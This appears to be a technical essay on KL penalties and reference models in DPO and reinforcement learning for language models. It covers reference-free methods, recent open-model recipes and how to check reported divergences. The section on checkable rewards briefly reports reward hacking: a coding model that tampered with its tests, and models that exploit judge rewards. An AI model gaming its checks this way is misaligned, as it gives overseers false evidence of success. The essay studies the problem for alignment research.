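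### When other models wrote the comparisons

The same mismatch is common in ordinary DPO. Developers often download a public preference dataset whose responses came from other models, then use their own SFT model as the reference. In the experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan, the Mistral SFT model was trained on a different dataset from the one that supplied the preference pairs.

DPO's loss depends only on the responses in the compared pairs, as in the earlier example with responses a, b and c. If other models wrote the pairs, the SFT model's usual response may not be among them. Suppose the reference gives its usual response 98% of the time and the two compared responses 1% each. Training can reach the same low loss whether the usual response stays at 98% or almost disappears. The outcome depends on how changes to the weights affect the usual response, which nobody evaluated.

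The usual fix is to fine-tune the SFT model on the preferred responses first, then use the result as both the starting model and the reference. The model's typical output then resembles the responses people compared, so the comparisons are more relevant to what it will write. Developers can also add a loss for imitating the preferred responses during DPO, as RPO does. *RbtAct* (2026), which trains a model to write useful feedback on research papers, adds such a loss with a small weight and keeps the SFT model as a fixed reference.

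Fine-tuning first has two drawbacks. Any fault in the preferred responses becomes part of the reference, and the penalty then discourages the model from moving away from it. The KL divergence from the new reference also leaves out whatever the extra fine-tuning changed, so developers who want to know whether alignment made the original SFT model worse also have to measure the change from that model.

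### References with faults

In the KL-penalized optimum, a bad tendency in the reference persists unless the reward against it is large enough relative to $\beta$. Suppose the reference makes the worse of two responses $e^{20}$ times as likely as the better one, which can easily happen with long responses. For the two to become equally likely, the better response's reward must be higher by 2 at $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 0.2 at $\beta = 0.01$. In DPO, this difference has to appear in the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$.

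Experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan show the same effect. The Mistral SFT model ranked 43.5% of held-out pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. After DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit reward ranked 71.8% correctly, but the model's own probabilities ranked only 49.5% correctly. With $\beta = 0.01$, the implicit reward's accuracy rose only slightly, to 75.1%, while the model's own accuracy rose to 60.5%. In both cases DPO had learned which responses were better, but the stronger penalty, $\beta = 0.1$, preserved more of the reference's mistakes.

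This is good evidence that a penalty can preserve a fault, but the fault here is mild. A response's total probability also depends on its length, so a wrong ranking doesn't always mean the model would write something bad. The model with the best ranking result, 70.4%, had one of the lower win rates. A cleaner test would plant a known harmful habit in the reference, train with several penalty strengths on a reward that partly detects the habit, and count how often each trained model still shows it.

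In research on safety drift, Cho and colleagues found that a mathematics model that gave harmful responses to most dangerous requests became safer only because training moved it away from its starting point. A developer who knows that a reference model is unsafe should repair or replace it before using it as a baseline.

### Preference training without a reference

Some methods avoid the problem by removing the reference from the loss. The simplest replaces DPO's log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ with $\log \pi$. Liu, Liu and Cohan proved that this is equivalent to maximizing reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, the same as under a KL penalty with a reference that makes every string equally likely. Fluent text and gibberish with the same reward would then have the same probability, so this method in effect uses a very poor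 reference.

In practice, training still starts from the SFT model and stops early, which limits the harm. With the Mistral model, the best win rate was 12.8%, compared with 16.3% for DPO, and the responses were about twice as long as DPO's. A third variant, whose reference was the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt, reached 13.6%.

Practical reference-free methods add some other restraint. ORPO adds a loss for imitating the preferred responses. SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, so that a long response doesn't score lower simply because it has more tokens. ORPO's win rate of 14.7% was higher than the 13.4% of a DPO model trained at $\beta = 0.1$, but lower than the 16.3% that DPO reached with a tuned penalty. The comparison did not include SimPO, and it favored DPO by choosing its penalty on the benchmark itself. Still, it shows that a badly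 tuned reference penalty can make a reference-free method look like an improvement.

### What recent open models do

Developers of reasoning models and agents have gone further and removed the KL penalty from reinforcement learning. Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 differ on how far to go.

DeepSeek kept the penalty but varied its strength. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none at all, can work better in domains such as mathematics. The model's developers also corrected the $k_3$ penalty that GRPO normally differentiates. They multiply $k_3$ by the ratio of the current policy to the policy that produced the sample. When those two policies are equal, the derivative with respect to a token's log-probability is

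$$\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1 + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) + \left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\right) = \log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

The first bracket comes from the new ratio and the second from $k_3$ itself. Without the correction, only the second bracket remains, and its magnitude grows without bound as a token becomes rarer than in the reference. If a token's probability falls from 1% to one in a million, the uncorrected weight is −9,999 and the corrected one is −9.2. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that such noisy updates accumulated and made training unstable.

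The developers of GLM-5, an open model for coding and agent tasks, removed the penalty from their reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement", as *GLM-5* (2026) puts it. They found, however, that training on one goal after another wore away skills the model had learned earlier. They therefore ended with a stage of distillation in which the final checkpoints of earlier stages acted as teachers. In that stage the model earns

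$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

for each token it produces, on prompts from the teacher's own training set. The average of this quantity is minus the KL divergence from the teacher. So the developers dropped the pull towards a baseline during reasoning training and restored it at the end, with several baselines, each applied only to the prompts it was good at.

Lambert's *Lecture 10* lists the Kimi models from K2 to K3 among those with no KL penalty or reference policy, which matches the earlier account of K2's loss. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the latest of these models, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

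Lambert also worked on *Tmax* (2026), a recipe for training agents that use a computer terminal. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with it solved 33% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Lambert, the team found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set the penalty to zero in the final recipe. *DeepTool* (2026) and *Terminal-RSI* (2026) also set it to zero. ProRL keeps the penalty but resets the reference. *FG-ExPO* (2026) weakens the penalty on batches where the model's success rate is low and strengthens it where the rate is high.

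Most of the recipes without a penalty still limit how far the policy moves from the version that produced the current batch. Lambert argues that limiting this drift has become the more urgent problem. An agent may take more than 20 turns on a task, its weights may change while it is still working, and the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on it. In *Tmax*, training became less stable when tasks ran beyond ten turns, but not when they ran for fewer than five. GLM-5's training discards any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the generation and training software.

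*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a small controlled example. Its GRPO runs penalized distance from a snapshot of the policy that generated the samples. When the researchers removed that penalty, training collapsed on tasks with rare rewards, and errors increased. These models began from random weights, so there was no SFT model to stay close to. The result therefore supports staying near the sampling policy but gives no evidence about staying near the original model.

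Clipping is easy to confuse with a KL penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference. *DeepTool* describes clipping as a way to prevent excessive deviation from the "reference policy", but clipping normally limits only the change in each round. The formula for the KL-penalized optimum doesn't describe runs without a KL penalty, as *Terminal-RSI* notes about its own training.

### Do checkable rewards need an anchor?

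Lambert's main argument for dropping the penalty is that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. A reward model is reliable only near the responses that people compared, while a program that checks a final answer against the correct one works equally well on a solution unlike anything the reference would write. With such a program, a penalty steers the model away from good solutions as well as bad ones.

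A second argument is that reinforcement learning tends to stay close to its starting point anyway. Lambert's *Regularization* describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that among the policies that solve a new task, training on the model's own samples favours those with a small KL divergence from the original. Lambert also describes a navigation task in which researchers trained a model on directions such as north and east, then tested it on left and right. Accuracy on left and right rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

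However, a model can game a reward even when a program computes it. In the earlier example of a coding model that sometimes tampered with its tests, every tampered attempt passed, so training made tampering more common. Rewards described as "checkable" can also come from judge models, which the GLM-5 team used alongside other evaluation systems to produce the pass-or-fail rewards in its reasoning stage. Even if a judge outputs only 0 or 1, it is a learned model whose mistakes the model in training can exploit. *GLM-5* warns that reward models which score outcomes are susceptible to reward hacking.

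Even a perfect check covers only the task at hand. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that without a penalty the objective contains no reference to the base model, so the model can forget what the reward doesn't test. GLM-5's final stage suggests this happens in practice. Korbak and colleagues made the related point that an accurate reward does not protect variety.

The case for a weak anchor is therefore strong for mathematics with exact answers, and much weaker for tasks where a program checks only part of what matters. DeepSeek sets the anchor's strength by domain, which fits this difference better than a single rule would. Developers who remove the penalty can still monitor the KL divergence from the original model. Lambert shows an example from an OLMo-2 run of about a million episodes. The reward climbed steadily while the divergence rose and then fluctuated,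 which Lambert calls a healthy pattern.

### Distance depends on the prompts

A KL divergence between two language models is an average over prompts as well as responses, so its value depends on the set of prompts. Suppose training changes a model's behaviour by 5 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average is only 0.005 nats, but 5 nats on an affected prompt is enough to raise the probability of a response from one in a million to 41%.

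Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, make the choice of prompts explicit. They select training examples for supervised fine-tuning so that a model improves at one task while changing little on a chosen set of other prompts. They call this set the "reference distribution", but it contains prompts, and the baseline policy is the model before fine-tuning. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the divergence on those prompts is approximately

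$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights affects the model's output on the chosen prompts. The method searches for examples whose combined effect helps the target task while keeping the change in that output, as measured by $F$, within a set limit.

A budget on $D$ limits harm only on those prompts, where the average increase in the probability of any set of bad outputs is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. A divergence of 0.0002 nats therefore allows an increase of up to one percentage point, and 0.02 nats allows up to ten.

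Jung and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on 15% of 20,000 coding examples, selected to preserve its behaviour on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes. The share of coding problems it solved rose by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for a random selection. Its StereoSet score changed by 0.15, compared with 0.54 for the random selection and about 1 for three other selection methods. The standard deviations over three runs were between 0.5 and 0.7, so the difference could be due to chance. A smaller change also counts as better on this measure, so a method can score well by preserving whatever stereotypes the base model already had.

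A medical experiment shows a clearer trade-off. Accuracy on medical questions rose by 1.5 points with *SAFE-DRIFT* and by 2.1 to 3.9 points with the other methods. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fell by 3.8 points with *SAFE-DRIFT* and by 6.2 to 8.3 points with the others. In a third experiment, on emotional support conversations, the protected skill, school mathematics, improved by 8.4 points. KL divergence measures how much behaviour changed but not whether it improved.

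Jung and colleagues acknowledge that their measure underestimates drift if the chosen prompts miss an important behaviour. They also warn that the approximation may fail in reinforcement learning, where the weights can change much more.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the *new* task's prompts, and it still predicted how much the model forgot about older tasks, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This seems to suggest that the choice of prompts matters less, but they were predicting average performance on earlier tasks, which tends to fall when a model changes broadly. A change confined to a few kinds of request, such as requests for dangerous information, might hardly affect either that average or the measured KL divergence.

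### Checks before trusting a KL figure

Developers can first load the same weights as both the policy and the reference. The reported divergence should be zero, and any other result points to a bug, such as a different prompt format for the two models. They can then check whether the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute the same probabilities. A discrepancy of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 20,000 tokens. Some software also leaves out unlikely tokens when it samples, so the responses don't come from the policy whose probabilities the code uses, and the average log-ratio is no longer that policy's KL divergence.

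The estimator needs checking as well. Half the squared log-ratio, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls $k_2$, gives the right gradient but the wrong value. In the earlier example of frank and flattering responses, the true divergence is 1.61 nats, but the average of $k_2$ is 3.94. Code that trains with $k_2$ should log $k_1$ or $k_3$ separately. Code can also log a correct divergence while applying no effective penalty, as Shah and colleagues showed when $k_1$ is used in the loss. A simple test is a short run with the penalty ten times as strong. If the divergence doesn't fall, the penalty probably isn't working.

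Developers who publish a distance from the baseline should specify which checkpoint they used as the reference, the order of the two policies, and whether the number is per token or per response. After a reset, a merge or an extra round of fine-tuning, they should also measure the distance from the original SFT model. If they trained with several references, they should report the distance from each one.

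Developers should measure the divergence on prompts from outside the training set, including requests the model should refuse, and report each group separately. The average can hide a large change on a few prompts, so they should also read the sampled responses with the highest log-ratios, which are those whose probability has grown most since the reference. If the policy has found an exploit and the sample contains it, the exploit is likely to be among these responses.
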